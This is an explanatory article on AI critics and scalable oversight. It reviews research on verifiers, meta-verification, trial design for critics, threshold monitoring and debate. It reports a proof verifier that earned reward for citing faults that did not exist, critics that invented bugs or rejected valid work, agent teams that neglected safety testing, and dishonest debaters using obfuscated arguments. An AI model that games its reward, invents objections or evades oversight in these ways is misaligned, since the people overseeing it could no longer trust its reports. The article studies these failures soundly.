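CriticGPT invented bugs and raised nitpicks much more often than people did. In one published critique, it reviewed a function that ChatGPT had written to open files only inside the folder "/safedir". The function checked only whether the path started with that text, and CriticGPT correctly objected that a folder with a similar name would get through. It also complained that the function printed error messages and opened files only for reading, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated how serious these points were.

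A search procedure let the researchers choose how many comments the critic made. It forced the model to quote a passage and comment on it, generated several versions, kept the ones with the highest reward-model scores and repeated the process. From 28 candidate critiques, it chose the one with the highest total:

total = reward-model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus produced longer critiques that missed fewer serious problems but contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting was best. Contractors working with CriticGPT's comments produced a better balance than any setting of the search. They often deleted comments and less often added their own, so they acted largely as the second check in the example above.

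OpenAI's later work put more weight on avoiding false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that can read the whole code repository and run the code. With GPT-5, both abilities together led to more critical bugs caught and fewer false alarms than showing the model only the change. They suggest raising an objection only if its expected value is positive:

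value = p(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − p(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a sound objection saves an hour, checking any objection takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes 10 more. An objection is then worth raising if it has at least a 29% chance of being right. In the example's unsorted list, 31% of objections are right, which is just above that threshold. If a missed error would waste a week, objections much less likely to be right would also be worth checking.

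Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, but they may have given in to some wrong comments and ignored some sound ones, so the share that were right could be higher or lower. Trębacz and colleagues also use automated checks while training models to write code. There they prefer to catch as many errors as possible, because a false alarm doesn't take up a developer's time.

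In Anthropic's code review tool, several agents each look for a different kind of problem, and a separate step then checks their findings against what the code actually does, according to the *Code Review* documentation. The tool merges duplicates and ranks the remaining findings by severity. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Busy engineers may not mark every finding they disagree with, so the true rate of false alarms could be higher.

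### Checking the critic's objections

A critic can reach the right verdict for an invented reason. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier, in effect a critic for mathematical proofs, to score each proof 1 if it was sound, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. They rewarded it according to how close its score was to an expert's, but found that it could get the full reward for correctly giving a flawed proof 0 even if the fault it cited did not exist.

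To prevent this, they trained a meta-verifier, which reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis. It judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating then became part of the verifier's reward:

reward = correct format × accuracy of the score × quality of the analysis

Because the terms are multiplied, an analysis with a quality of 0 received no reward even if the score was right. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were just as accurate as before. But the same meta-verifier supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so independent experts might have found a smaller gain.

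Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and they used this to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier analyses a proof many times independently.
2. Several meta-verification calls examine each analysis that reports a fault, and the analysis counts only if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof the lowest score that any analysis gave it, the proof receives that score. If no reported fault survives, it counts as sound.
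4. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to an expert.

In this procedure, any single call can raise an objection, and a majority vote decides only whether the reported fault is real.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 888 model-written proofs that had expert annotations and were chosen because they were hard to judge. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55% of them for reasons that agreed with the experts' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on a wrong or incomplete reason, and someone who repaired only the reported fault could leave the real one in place.

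Kong and colleagues also compared two ways of training a verifier. Rewarding only the verdict produced a verifier that rejected 67% of invalid proofs, and rewarding sound reasons as well raised this to 72%. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference could be due to chance.

A user can apply the same idea without training anything. In a fresh call for each objection, the user supplies the objection, the relevant passage and the evidence, and asks whether the fault exists and whether it affects the conclusion. The call should leave out the critic's other objections, since a long list of faults might make each one seem more credible.

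### Rules for accepting an objection

The judge can reject vague objections early by requiring each one to name a location and include evidence. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) gives a formal version of this requirement. It defines a critique as a claim together with a witness, which is something that lets another party evaluate the claim. If the claim is that an answer is wrong, the witness might be a counterexample, a failing test or an internal contradiction. If the claim is that the question is ambiguous, the witness might be two incompatible readings. The critique is valid only if the witness passes a check.

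An objection without evidence may still be right, so the judge should return it to the critic once and ask what evidence would show the fault. If the critic can't answer, the objection stays on record but leads to no change.

When a test and an argument disagree, the judge should normally follow the test. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) built *ProofCouncil*, a system for open mathematical problems in which one agent writes a proof, another criticises it, and a third can run computations. In several cases, the computing agent found counterexamples to intermediate claims in the drafts, which showed that the claims were false regardless of any argument for them. The judge needs to confirm that the test addresses the objection, because a test can run correctly and answer a different question, as in POPPER's false positive on RAB39A.

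An objection can also be literally correct and still not matter. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a checker that caught all 10 invalid proofs in a small test but accepted only 8 of 11 valid ones. It rejected one valid proof because the stated definition allowed certain matrix entries to be zero, which would have made a later division impossible. Experts in that field assume the entries are positive, so the proof should be kept and the assumption stated.

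The judge should decide separately whether an objection is true and how much it matters. The experts who annotated proofs for Kong and colleagues distinguished fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction can fix. They read each proof to the end, because the first error was often recoverable and the fatal one came later.

The next table applies these rules to four invented objections to the report that blamed a database driver for server crashes.

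| Objection | Evidence | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One site had the same crashes before it installed the driver | Log entries and the installation date | Accept as serious after rerunning the query; the driver can't explain all the crashes |
| The report counts two crashes twice | The duplicate log entries | Accept as minor; correct the total |
| The sample may be too small | None | Return to the critic and ask what result a larger sample might change |
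| A failing power supply explains the crashes better | An argument, but no test | Leave undecided until someone compares machines that share the supply |

The generator should receive the objections as claims to examine, without instructions to fix them. A suitable message would be:

> A reviewer raised the points below. Some may be wrong. For each one, say whether you agree and give evidence, such as a test, a calculation or a passage from a source. Do not change the output yet.

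The generator's reply is useful when it contains evidence the critic lacked, such as a requirement the user added later. The generator's agreement or disagreement alone shouldn't determine whether to accept an objection, since it may reject valid objections or accept mistaken ones.

### Generators that yield and critics that always object

If a generator accepts every objection, the critic's false alarms introduce errors into the output. Self-correction can spoil right answers in the same way, and GPT-5.5's reviews spoiled some of Claude Opus 4.7's correct programs.

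A generator can also accept sound objections without improving the work. Schmitt and colleagues found that *ProofCouncil* often got stuck repairing one gap in a proof when the proof needed a different approach. If several repairs of the same passage fail, the judge should check whether the conclusion or the method is wrong instead of requesting another repair.

The opposite problem is a critic that always finds fault. Users may create one deliberately, because models tend to be too positive about the work they review. In *AI-Driven Scholarly Peer Review via Persistent Workflow Prompting, Meta-Prompting, and Meta-Reasoning*, Markhasin (2025) gave models a negative persona for reviewing chemistry papers, and they identified major flaws in a test paper. But the demonstration used one paper with known problems, so it doesn't show how the same reviewer would treat a sound one.

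In the example with 100 claims, suppose a hostile instruction makes the critic flag 9 of the 10 wrong claims and 45 of the 90 right ones. The critic catches three more errors than before, but only 17% of its objections are now right, and the judge has to read 54 objections instead of about 20.

A critic can be too strict even without a hostile prompt. In tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated harmless omissions or unusual wording or notation as real errors. Claude Opus 4.8 was too lenient, accepting 96% of the valid proofs but rejecting only 38% of the invalid ones.

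Training can also make a critic reject too much valid work. When Kong and colleagues added difficult proofs, most of them invalid, to their verifier's training data, the share of valid proofs it accepted fell from 66% to 57%. They then added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using the experts' corrections. Acceptance of valid proofs rose to 81%, while the share of invalid proofs it rejected fell only from 80% to 77%. A critic evidently needs examples of correct work as well as faulty work. For a user who only writes prompts, the nearest equivalent is to include a few examples of sound output with the reply "no serious objection".

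### When to stop

Each round of criticism gives the critic another chance to object to a correct claim. If it does so 15% of the time and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one wrong objection to that claim is 56% after five rounds. "Continue until the critic has no objections" is a poor rule because a sound report may never pass.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical way to account for repeated checking in systems that score an agent's work after every step. It uses past runs with known outcomes to estimate how much more typical a sequence of scores is of failed runs than of successful ones. The alarm threshold accounts for repeated checking because it is set above most of the highest estimates that successful runs reached at any step.

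The method needs at least 29 past successes to set a threshold with 95% confidence that no more than 10% of successful runs will trigger an alarm. It also needs other runs for the estimates, and the guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the old ones. A user with one report and no records can't calculate this threshold and needs a simpler rule.

A workable rule is to stop when a new round brings only minor points, no accepted serious objection remains open, and a fresh critic also finds nothing serious. *ProofCouncil* uses a fresh critic in this way. Its regular critic keeps its review history for up to three rounds before the system resets it. If that critic accepts a proof, a new critic with no history must accept it too, and the author must also mark the proof as ready. On one problem, the regular critic accepted drafts in seven rounds, and fresh critics rejected every one. Human referees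 later found the submitted solution incomplete. This one case suggests that a critic that follows a draft through several revisions can lose some of its independence, even if it never reads the author's reasoning.

An objection labelled "minor" can also turn out to be serious. On another problem, the critic accepted a proof that depended on a technical claim that neither the proof nor its references established. Schmitt and colleagues later gave the proof to GPT-5.5-Pro on its own. The model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions, and it identified the full gap only after it was given a human solution. Before dismissing an objection as minor, the judge should consider how the conclusion would change if the objection were right and nobody could fix the flaw.

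The process also needs a limit on time or money. *ProofCouncil* stops when it reaches its maximum number of rounds, its budget or its deadline, even without an accepted proof. On one problem, its critic rejected every version, but the referees judged the final proof correct apart from minor revisions. Discarding all unapproved work would have lost that proof, so when the limit is reached, the user should receive the latest version with its unresolved objections.

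In Shao and colleagues' most intensive search, the system stopped after 16 rounds or once a proof had passed all 64 checks. Kong and colleagues accept a proof only if it passes all eight independent checks. Compared with a single check, this rule raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81% to 79%. With a stricter critic, the same rule would reject many more valid proofs.

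### Who decides

If several agents review one another's work, each may assume that another will deal with a problem. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this with five Claude models. In one task, agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible with the available data, so the agents had to choose which one to sacrifice.

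A single agent usually protected more patients than a team with one manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Team members were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they often didn't see how many cases it missed. When they did see the problem, they were less likely to fix it.

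Srinivasan and colleagues tried to close the gap with reviews. In different versions, a dedicated reviewer checked each programmer's work, the programmers checked each other's, or the manager checked everything. None of these reliably helped, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety didn't reliably help either.

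Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the finished program and could edit anyone's files. Results were best when the manager also wrote a document at the start setting out the safety requirements. The next table gives average gains over the ordinary team in the sepsis task and in a second task, where agents built a news recommender with the safety goal of avoiding misinformation.

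| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group chat | +12.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Safety document | +15.2 points | +5.3 points |
| Safety lead | +26.4 points | +1.5 points |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 points | +8.5 points |
| Single agent | +24.1 points | +12.4 points |

The lead alone made almost no difference to the recommender. Even in the sepsis task, its effect ranged from a 79-point gain with Mythos Preview to no gain with Claude Opus 4.1. A named decision-maker evidently also needs a clear statement of what to protect.

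The experiment is also only indirect evidence about critics, because it measured how agents balanced two conflicting goals and not whether the lead could tell sound objections from false alarms. A program could score perfectly on safety by treating everyone. But the reviews failed partly because no one was specifically responsible for testing the finished product or acting on the result, and a critic's objections can go unanswered for the same reason.

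One named judge should therefore make the final decision on each objection, using written criteria and with the authority to change any part of the output. The critic and the generator are poor choices because each would be judging its own work. For routine tasks, a separate model call can decide, with a program running whatever tests are possible. When an error would have serious consequences, a person should decide. Anthropic requires this for its own code reviews, where the tool can comment on a change but not approve it. For at least the most important claims, that person should also see the objections that the second check discarded, because a few of them will have been right.

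## Measuring whether the critic helps

A critic can find real errors and still not be worth keeping. The generator may do as much harm as good when it revises in response to the objections, or the user might have improved the output more by spending the same money another way. The safest way to find out is to test the critic on the kind of work the user does.

### A trial with five arms

Every arm starts from the same drafts. The user saves the generator's conversation right after each draft and makes a copy for each arm. All arms with a review use the same instructions for the generator's revision afterward.

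| Arm | Review | Compare it with | What the comparison isolates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | None | | |
| Self-review | One, in the generator's conversation | No review | Reviewing at all |
| Double self-review | Two, in the generator's conversation | Self-review | Repetition |
| Fresh review | One, in a fresh context | Self-review | Isolation |
| Fresh review with rivals | One, in a fresh context, with an instruction to propose and test rival explanations | Fresh review | The counter-hypothesis instruction |

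These comparisons work only if everything else stays the same, including the model, the language, the user's request, the evidence and the tools. They also need a plain prompt that doesn't ask for rival explanations but has the same token allowance as the one that does. Otherwise, any gain might come from the extra reasoning.

Song ran the three middle arms, so published comparisons exist for repetition and isolation, although the results were unstable and isolation was not the only difference. The only robust difference was between the fresh review and the double self-review, which differ in both isolation and the number of reviews. This result doesn't show whether a second review should take place in the same session or a fresh one, because the fresh session reviewed each artifact only once. Testing that would require a sixth arm, in which a fresh review follows a self-review.

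Song did not include a condition without review, though studies of self-correction often compare first answers with revised ones. No published work appears to compare a fresh review that asks for rival explanations with one that doesn't. This comparison is also the easiest to run, because it doesn't need the generator's conversation.

Deciding whether to keep an existing critic requires only two arms, the current arrangement and the best alternative use of the same money. The five arms are for finding out which part of the arrangement causes any gain.

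### Why planted errors flatter a critic

Planted errors are convenient because the experimenter knows where they are. But the generator often would not have made these errors itself, and the small models Tsui tested corrected far fewer of their natural errors than of the planted ones.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) compared planted errors with naturally occurring ones in a system that answers questions by querying a database, scores each answer and withholds those with low scores. When the researchers planted errors in correct answers, the checks that relied on a model as judge withheld 70% to 90% of them. The system withheld only 43.7% of the answers that were wrong to begin with, and it also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers on its first benchmark. Trials with planted errors need unaltered answers as controls, because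 this system often withheld those too, so part of the 70% to 90% did not come from detecting errors.

Human mistakes can cause similar trouble. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), judge models marked real students' solutions less accurately than artificial ones, whose errors were more predictable. The judges gave more than a quarter of the real solutions a badly wrong score, though the test covered only 14 problems.

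Natural errors aren't always harder than planted ones. *DataTrace* (2026) tested whether models could locate the cause of a fault in a data pipeline. GPT-5 succeeded on 43% of planted faults and 70% of natural ones, GPT-5-mini on 19% and 45%, and GPT-4o-mini on about 10% of both. There were only ten natural incidents, nearly all involving mistaken logic, while the planted faults were more varied. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, so planted errors may be good enough for ranking critics, but they are a poor basis for predicting how many errors a critic will catch in use.

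Khullar and colleagues found that testing a self-check on another model's drafts also overstates how well it works. The same can happen with a separate critic, since it is less likely to share the other model's blind spots.

To collect natural errors, the user can run the generator on real past tasks in its usual set-up and keep every draft, including the good ones. The user can then identify the errors using hidden tests, later corrections or expert readers. The critics being tested should not help with this step, because a list of errors that one critic caught would favour that critic and others like it.

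Even experts won't find every error, but comparing the lists of two who work separately can give a rough idea of how many they missed. If one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, of which they have found 50. The true total is probably higher, because both experts tend to find the easy ones.

### Scoring the findings

A finding should count as a hit only if it identifies the fault. Song's scoring program gave points for matching line numbers, keywords and error types, and counted anything with at least 2 points as a hit. An exact line match was worth 3, so a reviewer could get credit for an unrelated complaint about the right line. Nobody checked the matches by hand. A better method would be for people to judge whether each finding describes the known error, without knowing which arm it came from. A model can do most of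 the judging if its decisions agree with theirs on a sample.

Findings that match nothing on the list also need checking. Song's program counted them all as false alarms, including any real defects Claude had made before anyone planted the errors, so the precision figures of around 30% are probably too low. The user should sort these findings into real errors, harmless remarks and false claims, then report false alarms per document. Some of the documents should have no known errors.

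An evaluation of a critic also needs to record whether the review took place. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that rewrites an answer as a chain of steps, has judges check each step, and then certifies the answer or declines. In 52 of 88 completed cases, the system declined because it had failed to write the steps in the required form, so no judge read the argument. Counting those cases as rejections would have overstated how often the judges rejected an answer.

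### Scoring the revised output

The unreviewed arm has no findings to score, so the arms can be compared only on their final output. Even without that arm, detection would be an incomplete measure because a generator can respond badly to a sound objection. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, give a simple formula for the change in accuracy after revision:

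gain = (1 − p) × r − p × d

Revision changes accuracy by (1 − p)r − pd, where p is the share of drafts that were right before revision, r is the share of wrong drafts that the generator repairs, and d is the share of right drafts that it spoils. Suppose r is 30% and d is 5%. If p is 80%, accuracy rises by 0.20 × 0.30 − 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.02, or two percentage points. If p is 90%, accuracy falls by 1.5 points. The break-even value of p is r / (r + d), about 86% here, so a critic that helped can become harmful when the user upgrades to a generator that gets more drafts right before revision.

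In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash carried out tasks in simulated apps and reviewed its own progress after every two steps. It completed 55 of 160 tasks, compared with 78 without the reviews.

Failed model calls can also distort this measure. When a model judge chose among three programs, accuracy was on average 8.6 points lower than with a single attempt. Many of the losses occurred because the judge returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases raised accuracy to 3.6 points above a single attempt, without extra compute. A trial should therefore set in advance what happens when the critic fails, using the same rule that will apply in practice.

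### When the reference answer is wrong

All this scoring depends on knowing which drafts are right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, grading them against reference solutions by the experts who had contributed the problems. The initial grading marked several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers as mistakes. When the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the reference solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer agreed with the corrected one. Its final score was 49 out of 50, from a single run.

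Benchmarks often have flaws. Experts who re-graded six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found flaws in all six, and these flaws accounted for 63% of the error cases they audited.

In a critic trial, a wrong reference answer can make a correct draft look wrong. A critic that approves the draft is then scored as missing an error, while one that makes the same mistake as the reference is scored as catching one. This matters more as the generator gets better. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and faulty references make 2% of the 950 correct drafts look wrong, adding 19 apparent errors. A perfect critic would catch all 50 real errors, but its measured recall would be 50/69, or 72%.

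A reviewer who doesn't know which experimental arm each case came from should re-examine the cases where the critic and the reference disagree, and a random sample of those where they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the critic's score but never lower it.

### How many errors the trial needs

Suppose the plain fresh review finds 50% of the errors and the review with rivals finds 60%. If each arm reviewed a separate set of errors, the number needed would be:

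errors per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Detecting a five-point difference would take about four times as many errors.

The formula assumes the errors are independent, but a reviewer that misunderstands a document may miss every error in it. If each document contains m errors and the results within a document have a correlation of ρ, the required number of errors grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With five errors per document and a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the factor is 1.8, so each arm needs 693 errors in about 139 documents. Song's experiment had 150 errors in 30 documents.

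Giving every arm the same documents usually reduces the number. In such a paired comparison, the only informative errors are those that one arm finds and the other misses:

errors ≈ 7.84 × share of errors on which the arms disagree / difference²

If 20% of the errors are found only by the review with rivals and 10% only by the plain review, the two arms disagree on 30% of the errors, and about 235 errors are enough before any adjustment for documents. If the two arms' hits were unrelated, the arms would disagree on 50%, and pairing would not reduce the number of errors needed.

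Each arm should also review each document several times. In Song's three runs of the fresh review, the same model matched 56, 37 and 29 of the same 150 errors. Extra runs make each document's result more reliable, but they don't add documents, so the analysis should average the runs for each document before comparing arms.

Gupta and colleagues had a similar problem because their 105 certified answers came from only 47 questions. They used a paired bootstrap, which draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the runs for each one, and recalculates the difference between the methods. They repeated this 20,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval.

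It is best to write down the main comparison and the result that would justify keeping the critic before the trial begins. Venkat and Anjali redesigned their score after seeing its results on one benchmark, then froze the new rule before generating any answers for a second. The improvement held on the second benchmark, where AUROC rose from 0.566 to 0.725, but an extra check for empty query results did not meet the criterion they had set for it. Without that criterion, they could easily have presented the extra check as a success too.

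### Spending the same budget without a critic

A critic uses extra model calls, and extra calls can improve answers without any criticism. The simplest alternative is to ask the generator the same question several times and take the most common answer. A critic is hard to justify if it doesn't produce better answers than this method using the same amount of compute.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) reports 36 such comparisons on mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. None of the methods was significantly better than majority voting with the same number of generated tokens. Voting was significantly better in ten comparisons, but only two remained significant after a correction for all 36. For the largest model, repeated self-criticism and rewriting was 3.6 to 6.3 points less accurate than voting.

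Mirzaei also had each model pick the best of eight answers and compared this with a vote among the same eight. Voting was 5 to 17 points better for the two smaller models. For the largest it was only 1 or 2 points better, which could be chance, so the result may not apply to much stronger models.

Yang and colleagues tested newer models and counted every call toward the budget. On identical sets of three answers to mathematics problems, using a judge gave 186 correct submissions out of 292 and voting gave 182, again a difference that could be due to chance. Leaving out the judge saved 12% to 21% of the cost. On programming problems, running the candidates on the example tests supplied with each problem gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, while the judge gave 437 even with the rule for failed calls.

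The money spent on a critic could also go toward a stronger generator. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 of 60 mathematics problems in one attempt each, at about $0.10 per problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 52 with three attempts and a judge, at about $0.18, or half that at off-peak prices.

The result also depends on whether output tokens or total tokens are counted. The checking system that Gupta and colleagues tested used as many output tokens as 8 ordinary answers, but as many total tokens as 19, because the judges had so much to read. The system and a vote among 8 answers each answered 35% of the questions. Of the questions it answered, the system got 87.6% right and the vote got 82.9%, with a confidence interval for the difference of −8 to +19 points. A vote among 30 answers reached 92.7% accuracy while answering 41% of the questions, but used 1.57 times as many total tokens as the checking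 system.

Checking answers can work better than voting when the most common answer is often wrong. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), a trained verifier reduced selection errors on a number puzzle from 24.7% with voting to 3.1%. It did not help on questions where most of the answers were already right.

*V1* (2026) points out that voting also requires answers that a program can compare. It therefore doesn't work on whole essays. For the report on server crashes, the user could still generate several reports and choose the cause that most of them name, or use the critic's budget for a stronger model or a longer investigation.

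If the critic beats the alternatives, it may do so by solving the problem again rather than checking the answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) recommends a control in which the verifier answers the question without seeing the candidates. If the verifier's own answers are as accurate as the ones it selects, the user could make that model the generator instead.

### Setting a limit on false alarms

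Critics in different arms may object more or less readily, which makes their recall hard to compare. If they give scores, the user can set each critic's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of sound work, then count the errors each one catches. E-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues introduced in December 2025, sets such a threshold even for a verifier that scores an agent's work after every step.

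1. **Collect past runs.** The user needs the verifier's scores and the true outcome of each run, and divides the runs into two sets.
2. **Learn what failure looks like.** On the first set, a simple statistical model estimates the probability of success, g, from the scores so far. If s is the share of past runs that succeeded, the evidence of failure is (1 − g)/g × s/(1 − s). With g = 0.2 and s = 0.6, this is 4 × 1.5 = 6, meaning that the scores are six times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one.
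3. **Find the peaks.** For each successful run in the second set, E-valuator records the highest value that this ratio reached at any step.
4. **Set the threshold.** Suppose the user wants 95% confidence that at most 10% of successful runs will trigger an alarm. With 100 successful runs in the second set, the threshold is the fifth-highest peak.
5. **Watch new runs.** E-valuator raises an alarm the first time the ratio exceeds the threshold.

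Sadhuka and colleagues compared E-valuator with a cut-off on the verifier's raw scores, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. With a very loose limit of 40% false alarms, the raw-score cut-off caught 84% of failed runs but flagged 60% of successful ones. E-valuator caught 78% of failed runs and flagged 31% of successful ones. A few hundred past runs were enough to set up E-valuator.

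Stopping flagged runs early saves money, but the savings do not always justify the loss of accuracy. On a set of mathematics problems, it reduced token use by 16% but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%.

The limit applies to the share of successful runs that E-valuator flags, so when most runs succeed, many of its alarms can still be false. A new generator or a different kind of task requires new calibration data. A threshold also can't add information to the scores, so a critic that barely distinguishes good work from bad can stay within the limit only by missing most failures, which is a good reason to stop using that critic.

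## How an isolated critic compares with debate and with critics that assist a judge

Much of the research on model critics is part of scalable oversight, a field that studies how a person or a weak model can supervise a more capable system. The field's two main alternatives to the isolated critic are assisted judging and debate. In assisted judging, a critic comments on the output while a judge reviews it. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner.

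| | Isolated critic | Critic assisting a judge | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who speaks | The critic, once | The critic, once, alongside the judge's own review | Two models, usually for several rounds |
| What the speakers see | The request, output and evidence, but not the generator's conversation | The task and the output | The task, usually the evidence, and each other's earlier arguments |
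| What the judge sees | Objections and test results | The whole output, with the critic's comments | The arguments, and in some experiments not the evidence |
| Who decides | A named judge, after the tests | The reviewer, who can also add objections | The judge, by choosing a side |
| Cost | One to three model calls, plus the tests | One model call, plus a full review by the judge | Six model calls for three rounds, plus the judge's reading |

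The same critic can serve in either of the first two arrangements, which differ in whether the judge mainly rules on tested objections or reviews the whole output with the critic's help.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge may question the model. In the standard version, the experimenters assign the answer, and it is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it would give anyway. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. Chatbots don't normally argue for answers they would otherwise reject, so open consultancy is closer to ordinary use and is the fairer baseline.

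### Critics that assist a judge

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known early test of assisted judging in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

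People then listed every flaw they could find in summaries of longer texts. Those who saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws in about the same time. When the model had written the summary, people found at least one flaw in 78% of cases with the critiques and 54% without them.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether assisted readers listed more flaws simply because they accepted whatever the model suggested. They asked some writers to hide a flaw in their summary and record what it was. Readers with help found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without it. The writers also judged 71% of the objections from assisted readers to be valid, compared with 73% from unassisted readers. However, most of the additional flaws were minor, and the task was easy enough for a person to do alone in about ten minutes. OpenAI's later CriticGPT applied the same idea to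 code.

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can recognise a flaw without being able to state it. They had the model produce two answers to the same question, then chose between them using either the model's own estimate of whether each answer was flawed or its written critiques, with a person judging how serious each criticism was. If choosing by the estimates gives better answers, the model has some knowledge that its critiques leave out.

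For summaries, the estimates picked better answers than the critiques did, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. On addition problems and a reading test, the critiques did better. A gap can appear even when the model has not detected a particular error. For example, it might predict a flaw from a careless writer's style.

These models are very old, so the size of the gap may have changed. It is still worth asking a critic for the probability that the output is wrong as well as for its objections. If the critic reports a 70% chance of a serious error but doesn't identify one, the user has a reason to look further but not yet to change anything.

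How much assistance helps also depends on how the judge uses it, and people have confirmation bias too. In a preliminary experiment, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 192 people difficult two-option questions about law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants could talk to GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own, but people using it were right only 69% of the time. Those who also saw a model-written argument for each option were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model alone.

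In the main experiment, 106 freelancers read answers by GPT-4 and researched them online. Half also received a list of questions that the same model had written, meant to help them check its answers. The list gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

The list contained things to look up, but no claims that anything was wrong and no rival answers. A critic that provides both might have helped more, though the experiment didn't test this. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model had outperformed both people and models alone. On that study's factual questions, people did best when they talked to the model least. They may have answered what they knew and accepted the model's answer to everything else. That strategy improves the score but catches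 none of the model's errors on questions the person can't answer.

### Why a lie should be harder to defend

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises debate's central idea as the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

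A false conclusion usually needs at least one false supporting claim. The opponent chooses which claim to attack and needs to expose only one, so a dishonest debater has to make all of them look sound. The judge also has less to check. If the debaters dispute only step 143 of a 200-step argument, the judge can decide the debate by checking that step. The hope is that telling the truth wins when both debaters play as well as possible.

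The argument assumes that the opponent can find the false step and that the judge can recognise it as false. A dishonest debater could try to prevent this with an obfuscated argument, which is so long and tangled that nobody can locate the flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes progress on this problem through protocols with stricter rules about what each debater must establish. Most experiments use a much looser format, in which the judge reads the whole exchange and decides which side was more convincing.

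True claims may be little more persuasive than false ones when no opponent responds. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models were about equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims to people who were unsure of the answer. False claims were less successful with people who were confident in the truth. The advantage of truth was also smaller for language models than for human persuaders. These results suggest that a judge who hears only one side is poorly protected against false claims. They don't refute the argument for debate, which depends on an opponent answering those claims.

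### When the judge lacks the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provided the strongest early evidence for debate. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Each debater defended one of two answers for three rounds, writing up to 150 words per round. A program marked whether each quotation the debaters used appeared in the story.

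| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | about 93% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% expected |

The judge's accuracy fell when consultants were made more persuasive but rose when debaters were, because the debater with the right answer gained more than its opponent. This difference matters for any system that trains models on human approval, since such training also rewards persuasiveness.

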